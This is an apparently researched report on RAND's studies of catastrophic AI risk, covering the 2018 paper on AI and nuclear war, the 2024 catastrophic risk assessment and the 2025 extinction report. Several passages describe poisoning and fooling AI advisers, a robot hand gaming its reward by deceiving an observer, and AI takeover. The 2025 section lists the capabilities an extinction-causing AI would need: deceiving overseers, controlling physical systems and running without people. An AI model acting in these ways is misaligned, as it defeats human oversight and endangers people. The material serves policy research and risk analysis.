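# RAND's Center for Global Risk and Security and RAND's studies of catastrophic risk from AI

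## What was the Center for Global Risk and Security, and what did it say about AI?

RAND is a nonprofit, founded in 1948, that researches public policy, largely for the US government. It runs four federally funded research centers, three for the military and one for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It also uses donations to study questions too large or too new for its clients.

The Center for Global Risk and Security (CGRS) was a research center within RAND's International Programs. It had no fixed subject. Its job was to bring together researchers from different parts of RAND, in economics, health and technology as well as defense, to study risks to global security as a whole. A board of business leaders, philanthropists and former policymakers advised and supported it. obs-traffic.museum's *Center for Global Risk and Security*, a directory entry, describes some of the center's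 earlier work, on how to protect cultural property in wartime and stop the illicit trade in it.

Gregory Treverton, a longtime RAND analyst, directed the center until 2014. He left to chair the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US government's National Intelligence Estimates, and held that post until January 2017, according to USC's *Gregory F. Treverton*. RAND's *Andrew Parasiliti Named Director of Center for Global Risk and Security* (2014) announced his successor that August, a former editor in chief of the news site Al-Monitor who had once advised Senator Chuck Hagel on foreign policy. Parasiliti was still director in April 2018. It is unclear when the center stopped operating. It is not among the centers that RAND lists under its main division for emerging risks in 2026, nor does it appear in RAND's *Leadership*, which covers all the research divisions and advisory boards.

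The center's work on AI was part of Security 2040, a project on security threats up to the year 2040. RAND paid for the project with gifts from its supporters and its own operating income, not with money from a government client, according to RAND's *Security 2040* (2018). The first three papers covered 3D printing, the accelerating pace of technology and daily life, and AI. The AI paper was Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). Several more papers were under way at the time, including a study of quantum computing and encryption by Evan Peet and Michael Vermeer, according to RAND's *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon*. Vermeer later led RAND's 2025 report on whether AI could cause human extinction.

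CGRS wrote neither that report nor the assessment that Congress ordered in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC), which RAND runs for DHS, wrote the assessment. The three works come from three different places in RAND, and only one of them had a government sponsor:

| Work | RAND unit | Sponsor | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn on AI and nuclear war | CGRS | None; donors' gifts and RAND's operating income | 2018 |
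| *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* | HSOAC | DHS | 2024 |
| *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* | Global and Emerging Risks | None; donors' gifts and RAND's operating income | 2025 |

RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division now houses most of its research on advanced AI. Matan Chorev, previously the division's deputy, has headed it since March 2026, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). Two of its centers work mainly on AI. The Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) was formed on October 1, 2025, when RAND merged its Technology and Security Policy Center, which had studied how AI and biotechnology change the threats that countries face, with the Meselson Center, which had worked on biological threats. CAST's work ranges from protecting leading AI systems against theft and attack to studying "mirror life", hypothetical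 life built from mirror-image molecules. The other center studies the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, and has run hundreds of simulations for officials and executives, according to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. The division also includes a China center, a center on US grand strategy, a forecasting initiative and the Pardee Center, which looks at the very long term. Donors pay for much of the division's work, and this funding has caused a dispute. HSOAC is separate and belongs to RAND's homeland security division.

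### The 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war

Edward Geist is a historian of Russia, and Andrew Lohn is an engineer who worked on AI and computer security. They asked how AI might raise or lower the risk of nuclear war by 2040, and drew most of their material from three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017.

The first workshop, in Santa Monica, had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. The organizers gave them four possible futures to fill in: Russia pulls well ahead of the United States in strategic weapons, China reaches parity with both, Pakistan uses small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw, or a collapsing North Korea lashes out at its neighbors. The participants worked out what forces each side would have and looked for situations in which a nuclear state would want AI. The second workshop, in San Francisco, had 19 participants, including prominent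 AI researchers and nuclear weapon experts from the national laboratories, and most of the sharp disagreement happened there. The third, in Arlington, Virginia, had 15 participants, including some from the Army, the State Department and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They considered what to do about the problems the earlier groups had raised.

Geist and Lohn's argument starts from how deterrence works. A state's nuclear weapons deter an enemy who knows that enough of them would survive a surprise attack for the state to strike back. Geist and Lohn define first-strike stability as a situation in which no state can attack out of the blue without serious fear of a devastating reply. Crisis stability concerns whether a confrontation, such as the one over Cuba in 1962, stays under control once it has begun. Arms race stability holds when no side has a military inequality to exploit. These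 goals conflict. A threat of huge, automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack, but it is about the worst thing to have in place during a crisis, when leaders are moving nuclear forces to send signals that someone may misread.

Everything else, then, depends on survival. Missiles in fixed silos became vulnerable long ago as weapons grew more accurate, so the United States, Russia and China put warheads on submarines and on launchers that move by road or rail. Such launchers are safe because the enemy does not know where they are. Finding them largely means sifting data from satellites, drones and intercepted signals, and AI was improving quickly at that sort of work in 2017.

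If one state acquires a system that might locate most of a rival's launchers, it can gain without attacking, because the rival may back down in a crisis for fear of an attack. The rival may also respond more dangerously, by building more weapons, adopting a policy of launching as soon as it detects an attack, or firing first before it loses its weapons. These responses depend on what the rival believes, so the system does not have to work to cause them. Geist and Lohn worry about an AI that "works just well enough to feed uncertainty", and they suggest that a nearly effective system might be worse than one that fully works.

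They were more cautious about the engineering. They drew on an unpublished RAND model by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers of what it takes to destroy a moving launcher. Even if an attacker knows exactly where the launcher is when the attacking missile is fired, the launcher can drive away while the missile is in flight. On open ground, the area it could be in grows with the square of the flight time, so a weapon that takes ten minutes to arrive has to cover about four times as much ground as one that takes five. In the model, covering a single launcher takes three 475-kiloton warheads from Trident missiles with a ten-minute flight, or five 100-kiloton warheads. It takes only one or two accurate nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby. Even conventional weapons might be enough from a few minutes away, and a threat to use those is much easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war.

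To disarm a rival, an attacker must station weapons close to the rival's launchers as well as have better software, and the rival can see those weapons arrive. But their arrival would be extremely alarming, and the chance to use them would last only minutes at a time, so both sides would feel pressure to act quickly.

Geist and Lohn's main evidence that states react this way to capabilities that nobody has yet comes from Russia. In November 2015 Russian television showed, supposedly by accident, a briefing slide of Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would steer itself around defenses and carry a very large warhead to the American coast. Russia was also reinvesting in large silo-based missiles, a type it had once planned to give up. A silo is unlikely to survive a first strike, so a state that relies on such missiles has a strong reason to launch them while an attack is still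 under way. Geist and Lohn attribute both decisions to Russian fear that American technology would make the older deterrent useless. Their explanation is plausible, but it is an inference about motives, and the fear they describe was of missile defenses and precise weapons as well as AI.

The other danger they examined is an AI that advises leaders on whether to escalate. They thought it unlikely that anyone would connect an AI directly to the launchers. By 2040, however, a system might play parts of a military wargame better than any human, and commanders would then probably treat its suggestions as at least equal to those of their human advisers. Some workshop participants could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence a decision about nuclear war, but others easily could. Younger participants seemed more comfortable with the idea.

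Geist and Lohn saw two reasons why such trust might be a mistake. The first is that there has never been a nuclear exchange, so the system would have no real data to learn from, though they point out that humans have the same handicap. The second, more important reason is that an enemy in a nuclear crisis has every incentive to mislead the AI, whereas nobody is trying to mislead an AI that gives a driver directions. The enemy might break into the computers. It might corrupt the training data, for instance by setting a false precedent through years of deceptive behavior. Or it might feed a finished system misleading inputs, which does not require access to the system. Researchers had already altered images too slightly for a person to notice, so that a program would put them in whatever category the researchers chose. An enemy may also attack merely because it thinks it has found such a trick,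 for example by launching missiles in a pattern that it expects the AI to classify as harmless.

They also discuss at some length how AI could make nuclear war less likely. In 1983 the Soviet early warning system malfunctioned and reported an American attack that did not exist. More reliable warning would make such errors rarer and make it less risky for a state to stand ready to launch under attack. Better intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. If allies could see more, they might need fewer American weapons to feel safe, and a smaller arsenal would frighten rivals less. The boldest idea was for a state to give its rival a copy of the program that advises it on escalation, so that each side would know what the other would tolerate. The drawback is that the rival could then go right up to the limit of what the state would tolerate. Designers should in any case build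 the program to stay secure even if an enemy gets hold of it.

Geist and Lohn attach conditions to this case that look hard to meet: the rivals need equally good intelligence, genuinely peaceful intentions, and justified confidence in the machines. Better warning might also embolden an aggressor who relies on it to judge how far he can go. The workshop participants agreed that the risk would be greatest just after AI creates a new capability, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely, and should fall as the technology matures. This is somewhat reassuring if the new capability arrives in peacetime.

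Geist and Lohn sorted the experts into three camps. "Complacents" think the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance will still be too hard for AI in 2040, because the data are too poor and decoys too good. "Alarmists" think AI could make existing forces vulnerable, or could seem to, and many of them would keep it out of nuclear decisions entirely. Some had worked on earlier attempts to write algorithms for such decisions and had not liked what they saw. "Subversionists" start from how easily an adversary can fool an AI, which can lead them to either of the other camps' conclusions. Russia can relax if it is confident that it can hide its launchers from an American system, but an attacker may strike if it is confident that it can blind the other side's warning system.

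The camps also disagreed about how far AI would advance. Geist and Lohn considered futures ranging from a plateau in AI progress to superintelligence, meaning machines far beyond human intellectual ability. They set both extremes aside. They reasoned that a plateau would change little unless it came after much more progress, and that a superintelligence would either save humanity from nuclear war or destroy humanity, with nuclear weapons only one of many possible means. The one CGRS paper on AI and catastrophe is therefore about fallible machines that increase the danger of nuclear war, and it deliberately leaves out the scenario most people now mean by AI catastrophe.

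Workshops like these are good at producing arguments. At the San Francisco meeting, a group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that AI could track an enemy's launchers. A second group, which included a specialist in networks that learn to produce convincing fakes, replied that states would use those same techniques to hide them. Neither profession would necessarily have reached both conclusions alone. But three meetings with 50 places in total cannot establish a probability, and Geist and Lohn offer none. The participants are anonymous, and the paper reports no votes. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in AI safety than is typical of their field, so the view that there is little to worry about may have had too few defenders. They report that participants "appeared to agree" that advanced AI could severely damage nuclear stability,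 but not on how or why. Such agreement, among people invited to discuss the danger, is fairly weak evidence that the danger is large. The paper's better evidence is its argument about retaliation, which a reader can check, and its model of moving targets, which unfortunately RAND had not published.

Geist and Lohn wanted strategists to rework deterrence theory for a world with nine nuclear states and several overlapping rivalries. They suggested verifiable agreements to keep certain weapons a set distance from mobile launchers, which follows directly from the model. They also wanted any AI that advises on escalation to first go through rigorous tests in which people try to trick it, although testers can't think of everything an enemy might try. And they wanted the nuclear powers to begin talks while the technology is still new, and to include technologists as well as diplomats and officers.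 The workshop participants were mostly skeptical that AI itself could be controlled. Several AI researchers pointed out that few factories make the specialized chips, which might give a control regime a way to restrict AI, but many others doubted this. Some at the last workshop thought that control would require measures as extreme as interning AI researchers.

### What has happened since

The 2018 paper's picture of the technology is now dated. It said that most AI experts did not seem to regard superintelligence as imminent or inevitable, and CGRS could set that scenario aside. RAND now studies superintelligence regularly. In September 2026 it published a paper on US strategy toward superintelligence, and the summary in RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* refers to a growing number of experts who believe superintelligence is possible.

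The strategic questions have remained more relevant, and RAND has continued to study them. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues again called for deterrence theory to account for AI. They also called for wargames and for checks on whether new systems make escalation more likely. In 2025, Zachary Burdette and three RAND colleagues examined six ways AI might start a major war, including bad advice to leaders and unintended military action. According to RAND's summary of their article, they thought none was likely to cause such a war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises and nuclear deterrence still discourages aggression. This argument does not fully address Geist and Lohn's concern that AI might weaken deterrence itself.

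Governments have taken up one part of the problem, human control over military uses of AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House statement quoted in The Star's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported a broader understanding after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026 that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Eight days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how this would work.

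Geist and Lohn hoped for talks like these, but the promise covers the part of the problem that worried them least. Even the Soviet Union, which reportedly considered a system that would retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead, seems to have settled on a version that kept a human in the loop. The promise still allows a president to act on bad advice from a machine. And an AI that finds hidden launchers can frighten a rival into firing first, even when people are in charge on both sides.

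## How did RAND assess AI under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act?

Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk in December 2022, and DHS asked HSOAC for help with it. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), covers six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND presented it as new on October 31, 2024, in RAND Policy Currents' *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024). The list of examples in the U.S. Code doesn't name AI, but it ends with threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". The RAND team took this to mean AI and synthetic biology, and discussed synthetic biology under pandemics.

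The assessment is a review of published, unclassified research. The team searched databases on September 11, 2023, for English-language work published since January 2013. A small group then wrote the chapter on each threat. Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop covered AI. Edward Geist, who had co-written the 2018 paper on AI and nuclear war, covered nuclear war with Alvin Moon. Lathrop and Moon later worked on the 2025 extinction report.

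The search of Web of Science, the main database, returned 88 articles on AI. It left out conference papers, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work, and a separate search for preprints found only 16. The AI chapter cites conference papers and preprints that these searches didn't return, so RAND evidently looked further.

All the groups worked from the same questions: what could cause the catastrophe, what its consequences would be, how uncertain the answer is, whether the risk will change in the next decade, and what anyone can do about it.

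### What counts as a catastrophe

The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The definition of existential risk is narrower than the usual philosophical one. Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper started much of the academic work on the subject, also counted outcomes that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential, and Toby Ord follows him. Bostrom and Ord would call a worldwide dictatorship that everyone survived but nobody could ever overthrow an existential catastrophe, as they would a future in which AI runs everything and people live on without any say. Under the Act, either would be at most a global catastrophe.

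People define human extinction differently. Some researchers count a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, and philosophers disagree about whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would still count as humanity.

A paper submitted to the UN's disaster risk office sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. A numerical threshold is easier to apply, but Willis and colleagues point out that cardiovascular disease, which the definition doesn't seem meant to cover, kills more than 20 million people every year. The definition also seems to miss damage to governments or quality of life, as well as harm that builds up slowly. Willis and colleagues use the threshold alongside other measures, and they include slow harm, such as the kind that accumulates as AI spreads through critical infrastructure.

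RAND's researchers sorted consequences into four kinds. Mortality is the number of deaths, to the nearest power of ten. Ecosystem instability is damage to the natural systems people depend on, and societal instability is disruption of economies and governments. Reduced human capability, an idea taken from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, covers losses such as poor health or a lack of control over one's surroundings. The researchers thought deaths alone were too narrow a measure because an event that killed relatively few people could still stop civil society from functioning. Research on risk perception shows that people care about more than the death toll, and a government that counts only deaths may overlook useful ways to reduce a risk.

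This is a sensible list for AI, which might do great harm without killing many people, but the AI chapter makes little use of it. The volcano chapter estimates each kind of consequence and rates the authors' confidence, while the AI chapter does neither, so readers don't learn even roughly how many deaths the authors have in mind.

How much a government should spend on unlikely disasters is partly an ethical question, which the team did not try to settle. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they produce, have reason to put extinction first. By one estimate, 80 trillion people might still be born, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth a great deal. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that this reasoning would amount to a dictatorship of future generations over the present one. Other critics think that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention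 away from harm AI is already doing, such as to privacy. Some moral theories give more weight to people in one's own community, but they can be parochial, and they offer less guidance on which policies to choose.

Willis and colleagues borrow an idea from John Rawls and look for measures that people with different moral views could all accept, such as making communities more resilient. This approach works when one measure serves both purposes, but it doesn't help an official who must choose between funding research on runaway AI and funding checks on biased parole software. The dispute also matters less here than it might seem, because a catastrophe in the next 30 years would kill people alive now, and a government can want to prevent that without caring about trillions of future people.

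### Why AI gets no probability

Willis and colleagues traced how each catastrophe could unfold rather than building the assessment around probability multiplied by consequences, as risk analysts often do. Tracing the steps shows which are well understood and where someone could intervene. They had two main reasons for not relying on probabilities. First, the evidence is limited, because AI is new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and scientists understand little about extreme climate change. They thought that even a structured survey of experts would probably be inadequate for risks this new. Second, the six threats come from very different processes, so comparing them by probability would hide important differences between them.

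The volcano chapter shows what they could do with better evidence. A supereruption throws out about 1,000 cubic kilometers of material or more. Geologists estimate how often this happens from deposits in the rock and from layers of sulfur in polar ice. The most recent estimates are close to one every 15,000 years, or an annual probability of about 6.7 in 100,000. Congress asked about the next 30 years. The chance of at least one supereruption in that time is 1 − (1 − 0.000067)^30, or about 0.2%. The same arithmetic works for some of the other threats:

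| Threat | Estimate in the assessment | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | One every 10 million years or so | About 0.0003% |
| Supereruption | 6.7 in 100,000 per year | About 0.2% |
| Nuclear war (Martin Hellman's estimate) | About 1% per year | About 26% |
| AI catastrophe | None | None |

The 0.2% figure for a supereruption is less certain than it looks. Published estimates of the interval between supereruptions range from 14,300 to 714,000 years, and they have become shorter as geologists allowed for deposits that have eroded away or not been found. The figure also covers only the chance of an eruption. The team has low confidence in its estimate that the resulting cooling would kill hundreds of millions to billions of people. Publishing these numbers still helped readers, so imprecision alone is not a good reason to give no figure for AI.

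RAND's researchers also gave a range for nuclear war, although they consider its true probability unknowable. They printed a table of other people's estimates and summarized the range for this century as negligible to more than 80%. They could have done something similar for AI, because their AI chapter includes several estimates. In surveys of machine learning researchers from 2016 and 2022, the median answer was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. A similar survey in 2019 found 2%. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. But in the summary table, RAND's researchers describe the likelihood only as deeply uncertain, by which they mean that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works in the relevant respects, what the probabilities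 are, or how to value the outcomes.

The RAND team's caution is easier to defend in its decision not to add the threats together. The U.S. Code requires expert estimates of the cumulative risk over 30 years. Congress wanted estimates for single threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but it attached no such condition to the total. The duty to report falls on DHS rather than RAND, and the RAND team gave no total. Any total would depend almost entirely on its least reliable parts. Hellman, a mathematician, puts the chance of nuclear war at between 0.3% and 3% per year, or between 9% and 60% over 30 years. Volcanoes and asteroids would add little to the total by comparison, however carefully scientists study them. Still, a wide range with this explanation would have been useful to Congress and closer to what the law requires.

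The team's second reason for leaving out probabilities, that the threats are so different, is weaker. The differences are a good reason to publish more than a probability for each threat, as the team did, but they don't justify omitting it, since officials have to divide one budget among all the threats.

The authors also describe many likelihoods in words. They call an accidental nuclear launch by a badly designed AI the least likely of their nuclear scenarios. They think AI is about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, "which seems high as it is". Their own summary puts the chance of warming above 4°C at less than 1%, so it is hard to know what "high" means. With a number, someone could at least check later how good the judgment was.

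The assessment also uses two technical terms unusually. Statisticians normally call uncertainty "aleatory" when it comes from chance, like the roll of a die, and more knowledge will not remove it. They call it "epistemic" when it comes from ignorance, which research can reduce. Willis and colleagues nearly reverse these meanings, using "aleatory" for what is knowable in principle and "epistemic" for what is unknown and unknowable. They add that research can sometimes turn epistemic uncertainty into aleatory uncertainty, which is odd if the epistemic kind is unknowable.

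Their conclusions mostly hold despite the unusual definition. The advice to do research where it can help, and to prepare for many possible futures where it can't, depends only on distinguishing uncertainty that people can reduce from uncertainty that they can't. But the definition may make the decision not to use probabilities look more inevitable than it is. Under the usual definition, not knowing whether a nuclear war will happen is a kind of uncertainty that many analysts express as a probability.

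### How AI could lead to catastrophe

In the AI chapter, Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, especially dangers that depend on human decisions, because AI has no physical effect of its own, unlike an asteroid or a nuclear weapon. Someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, or an AI might influence an important system in ways that nobody wanted.

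The unintended cases often start with a specification failure, in which the goal people give the system is not quite the one they have in mind. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball, with a human observer judging its success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab and earned the reward. AI can also fail in situations unlike its training data, and attackers can cause failures deliberately. In one study, corrupting 0.1% of the training data was enough to cause a failure. Such errors are hard to find because even developers often can't tell why a system produced a given output. They are also hard to fix, since retraining is expensive and may hide the problem instead of removing it.

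On nuclear war, RAND's assessment mostly repeats the dangers described in the 2018 paper. AI could give leaders bad advice, such as a false report of an incoming attack, or make them too confident in a first strike.

The evidence on pandemics is mixed. In 2022 researchers took an AI meant for drug discovery, changed it to reward toxicity, and used it to generate new molecules for chemical weapons. They said it would be fairly easy for others to repeat this. But chemical weapons are not contagious, so the experiment is weak evidence about pandemics. In a more relevant study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, a language model suggested a cover story that someone could use to acquire a pandemic agent. Willis and colleagues add that knowledge is not enough, because an attacker also needs the equipment and has to make the agent.

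The environmental route to catastrophe is the least convincing. An AI that runs farms might cut down forests if nobody tells it that forests have value, but people already do this. RAND concedes that such activities are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that AI could also help people make better environmental decisions.

They also consider damage to institutions and infrastructure. In 2012 a fault in new trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day, and AI might make larger errors faster than people could reverse them. Attackers could corrupt the systems that detect intrusions at power plants, or send consumers fake discount offers that push electricity use into peak hours and cause blackouts. AI-generated propaganda might deepen political divisions. In their view, whether any of this became a global catastrophe would depend on how fragile and interconnected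 the systems already were.

RAND's last scenario is that AI takes control from humans. A system that became far more capable than people might have goals that conflict with theirs, gather power and resources, and be too clever for anyone to stop. RAND calls the likelihood of this over a century unknowable. It finds "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control in the next 30 years, and describes the ways this might lead to catastrophe as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

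This is the weakest part of the chapter. To support the claim about 30 years, the team cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo on whether language models' apparently sudden new abilities are a mirage. Neither topic settles the matter, because an AI would not have to be conscious to take control, and 30 years of steady progress could make it as capable as a few sudden jumps would. Elsewhere in the assessment, the team warns readers not to mistake low confidence for low probability, which is the mistake they would make if they took "no compelling evidence" as reassurance.

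### The quality of the evidence

Willis and colleagues expect the risk from AI to grow over the next decade as AI becomes more capable and more widely used, but they don't know by how much. They find little empirical evidence about its likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modeling to make up for that. Although AI might worsen other dangers in several ways, they see too little evidence to conclude that it would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

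On a chart of the six threats, the RAND team places "unaligned artificial general intelligence", or AGI whose goals conflict with human ones, in the corner for threats with global consequences and poor evidence. The chart shows AI's effects on existing risks separately. The team chose these positions by judgment rather than measurement.

The remark about philosophical circles was out of date before RAND released the assessment. According to the chapter itself, hundreds of AI experts and other notable figures declared in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A year later, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), a paper in *Science*, listed an irreversible loss of human control over AI among the risks of rapid progress. These documents don't prove that the danger is real, but they show that concern about it had spread well beyond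 philosophers.

Researchers have also continued to consult experts, despite the team's doubts about the method. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), written by the university's press office, describes a study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries ranked AI risks by priority. In a smaller RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US experts which laws and policies would make an AI catastrophe less likely. They used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which participants can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. Their question is easier than how likely a catastrophe is, and experts may be more useful on it. Studies like these improve the record of what experts believe, but they don't supply the direct evidence that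 the 2024 team found missing.

### What the assessment recommends

Most of the options Willis and colleagues list for AI aim at prevention. Developers can build safer systems and test them better, or pause development until safety rules are in place. Governments can set standards and control who gets specialized AI chips. Once a system is in use, people should monitor it, keep control of decisions in high-risk areas such as nuclear weapons, and be able to change the system or return to an earlier version. Willis and colleagues recognize that a company may not have enough reason to take these precautions, because it can profit from an AI system without suffering the harm its mistakes cause.

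For all six threats, RAND's assessment recommends that the United States and other countries fund more research, cooperate more, and assess a wide range of consequences. It recommends detailed plans only where the evidence is adequate, as it is for small asteroids and the local effects of volcanoes. For AI, it instead suggests using scenarios and exercises to find strategies that would work reasonably well in many possible futures.

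Under response and recovery, the entry for AI is "not applicable" because the authors think the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. That may be fair for a takeover by a superhuman AI, since it is hard to say what recovery would involve, but it makes little sense for the rest of the chapter, in which AI does its damage through nuclear wars, pandemics and infrastructure failures. The same team recommends stockpiles of food and medical supplies for nuclear war and faster development of medical countermeasures for pandemics, which would be just as useful if an AI had helped cause the disaster.

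## Does RAND think AI could cause human extinction?

RAND's researchers disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. *On the Geopolitics of AGI* introduces a RAND initiative that began in December 2023 and describes the initiative's work as "fueled by debate and disagreement". In early 2024 RAND put five of its researchers on a panel about whether AI is an existential risk. Two thought it was, two thought it wasn't, and one was unsure.

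Benjamin Boudreaux, who studies the ethics of new technology, was one of the two who said yes, but extinction wasn't his main concern. According to RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), he feared a "slow-moving catastrophe" like climate change, in which small harms get worse over time and wear away the institutions and agency that people need to live meaningful lives. In The Debrief's account of the same event, *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, he explained that the risk is existential either if humans die or if they stop doing anything meaningful and lose touch with one another. Only the first would count under the Act's definition. Jeff Alstott, who then directed RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, also said yes. He worried that AI could supply the knowledge people now lack to make biological weapons, and he mentioned the return of smallpox.

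Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra said no. Welburn's worst case was extreme inequality, with the owners of capital holding all the technology and making all the decisions, but he expected humanity to get through it. Kalra, who co-wrote the AI chapter of the 2024 assessment, called AI "gas on the fire" and was more afraid of the dangers it could worsen, such as climate change and nuclear war. She also pointed to how resilient humans have been over millions of years. That record is good evidence about long-standing dangers, like volcanoes and natural plagues, but much weaker evidence about a new one like AI.

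Edward Geist was the one who was unsure, and he compared AI to nuclear weapons. He said that today's nuclear weapons probably could not cause human extinction, but that a country could probably build an arsenal that would, "if it really wanted to".

Some people with ties to RAND have been more worried than the panel. Jan Brauner, who listed affiliations with RAND and Oxford, worked with Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) on an early version of *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, which warned of an irreversible loss of human control.

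### The 2025 extinction report

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed the study that became *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* and carried it out with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. In a May 2025 Scientific American article about the study, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he says they began as skeptics. They also doubted that forecasts help policymakers. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has said 10 to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that anyone who gives an estimate like that is "just making a wild guess".

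Vermeer's team set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The hypothesis assumes that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out for AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. One convincing scenario would disprove it. The team defined extinction as the death of every human, so the collapse of civilization didn't count if anyone survived. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They then worked through how an AI might use each of three dangers that people often call existential.

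RAND's researchers started with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025), which quotes the report at length, gives three ways that AI might lead to their use. A government might deliberately build AI into its nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive the people in charge with propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or it might break into nuclear systems itself if safeguards were weak.

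The team took these routes seriously but found no plausible way for any of them to end in extinction. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched every one, the explosions couldn't reach everybody. Fires in the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The result would be horrific, but some people would probably survive. This finding has little to do with AI. It depends on the size of today's arsenals, and Geist had said on the panel that someone could build a bigger one.

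Pathogens were harder to dismiss, but Vermeer uses a calculation to show how difficult it is to kill everyone. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's roughly 8 billion people would leave about 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

The survivors would be scattered, though. If they were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about 100 of them and a village of 1,000 would probably have none. They would have to find each other and grow food in a world where almost nothing worked. The authors acknowledge that the risk of extinction could be high even if a viable population survived, because so few people would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster. But the calculation also assumes that the disease reaches everyone, which is unlikely.

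RAND's researchers thought that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them around the world. The main obstacle to extinction was that people would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill the groups that had done so. For this it would need human helpers or very capable robots, as well as electricity and working computers at a time when the people who maintain them were dying. The researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out.

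The last danger was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction even if AI sped it up, because people could move, if necessary to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The authors call this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They were surer of the physical effect here than in the other scenarios, but they hesitated because AI's role was also the least clear. AI would have to organize production on that scale and hide it from international monitors, and a government that wanted to do this would face much the same problem.

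The authors concluded from the three scenarios that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would need extinction as its objective, and control of physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons. It would have to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and didn't realize what it was doing. It would also have to keep running without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed. Vermeer says that an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

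This gives governments reasonable warning signs: AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, run dangerous industrial equipment, deceive the people overseeing them, or can keep their own power and hardware running. Vermeer notes that developers are trying to make AI more autonomous and have already seen it scheme and deceive, and he thinks someone could build an AI with all four abilities without meaning to. AI that can keep itself running without people looks furthest off, since data centers still depend on human technicians and a working power grid.

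The authors conclude that human extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but is possible. They don't think it could happen by accident in any of their scenarios. They also acknowledge that a capable enemy might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to work almost perfectly.

However, the hypothesis was rather easy to defend. To refute it, a scenario had to show that AI was *conclusively* an extinction threat, so the hypothesis could hold even if AI were quite dangerous. The team also examined only three scenarios, so even if none of them clearly works, that is weak evidence about methods the team didn't examine.

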